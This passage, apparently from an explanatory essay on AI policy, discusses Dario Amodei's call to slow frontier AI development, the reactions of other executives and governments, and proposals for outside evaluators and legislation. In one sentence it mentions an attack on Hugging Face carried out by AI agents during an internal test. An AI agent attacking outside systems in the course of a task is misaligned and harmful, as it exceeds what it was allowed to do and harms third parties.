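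He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If that level were three doublings away, models would reach it in a year at the four-month rate. Gaining one extra year would require slowing the doubling time to eight months, and gaining two would require slowing it to twelve. AISI estimated an eight-month doubling time for security tasks in November 2025, when few people thought AI was moving slowly.

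Sam Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call too, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a released product, but it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in an internal test.

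All these executives have commercial interests in the outcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and a slowdown agreed among today's leading companies could keep them in the lead. Alberto notes in the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readers' interpretations ranged from a marketing ploy to a proposal that goes nowhere near far enough. These commercial interests are a good reason to want outside evaluators, though they don't make the argument wrong.

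President Trump refused, and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Each government apparently fears that a slowdown would benefit the other. The companies face the same dilemma, but fewer people are able to impose a penalty on governments.

In November, Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and is not a fixed probability that they must accept or refuse. A grant clause applies the same idea to one project at a time. Legislation could extend it to companies that never seek a grant, but Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override a presidential veto.
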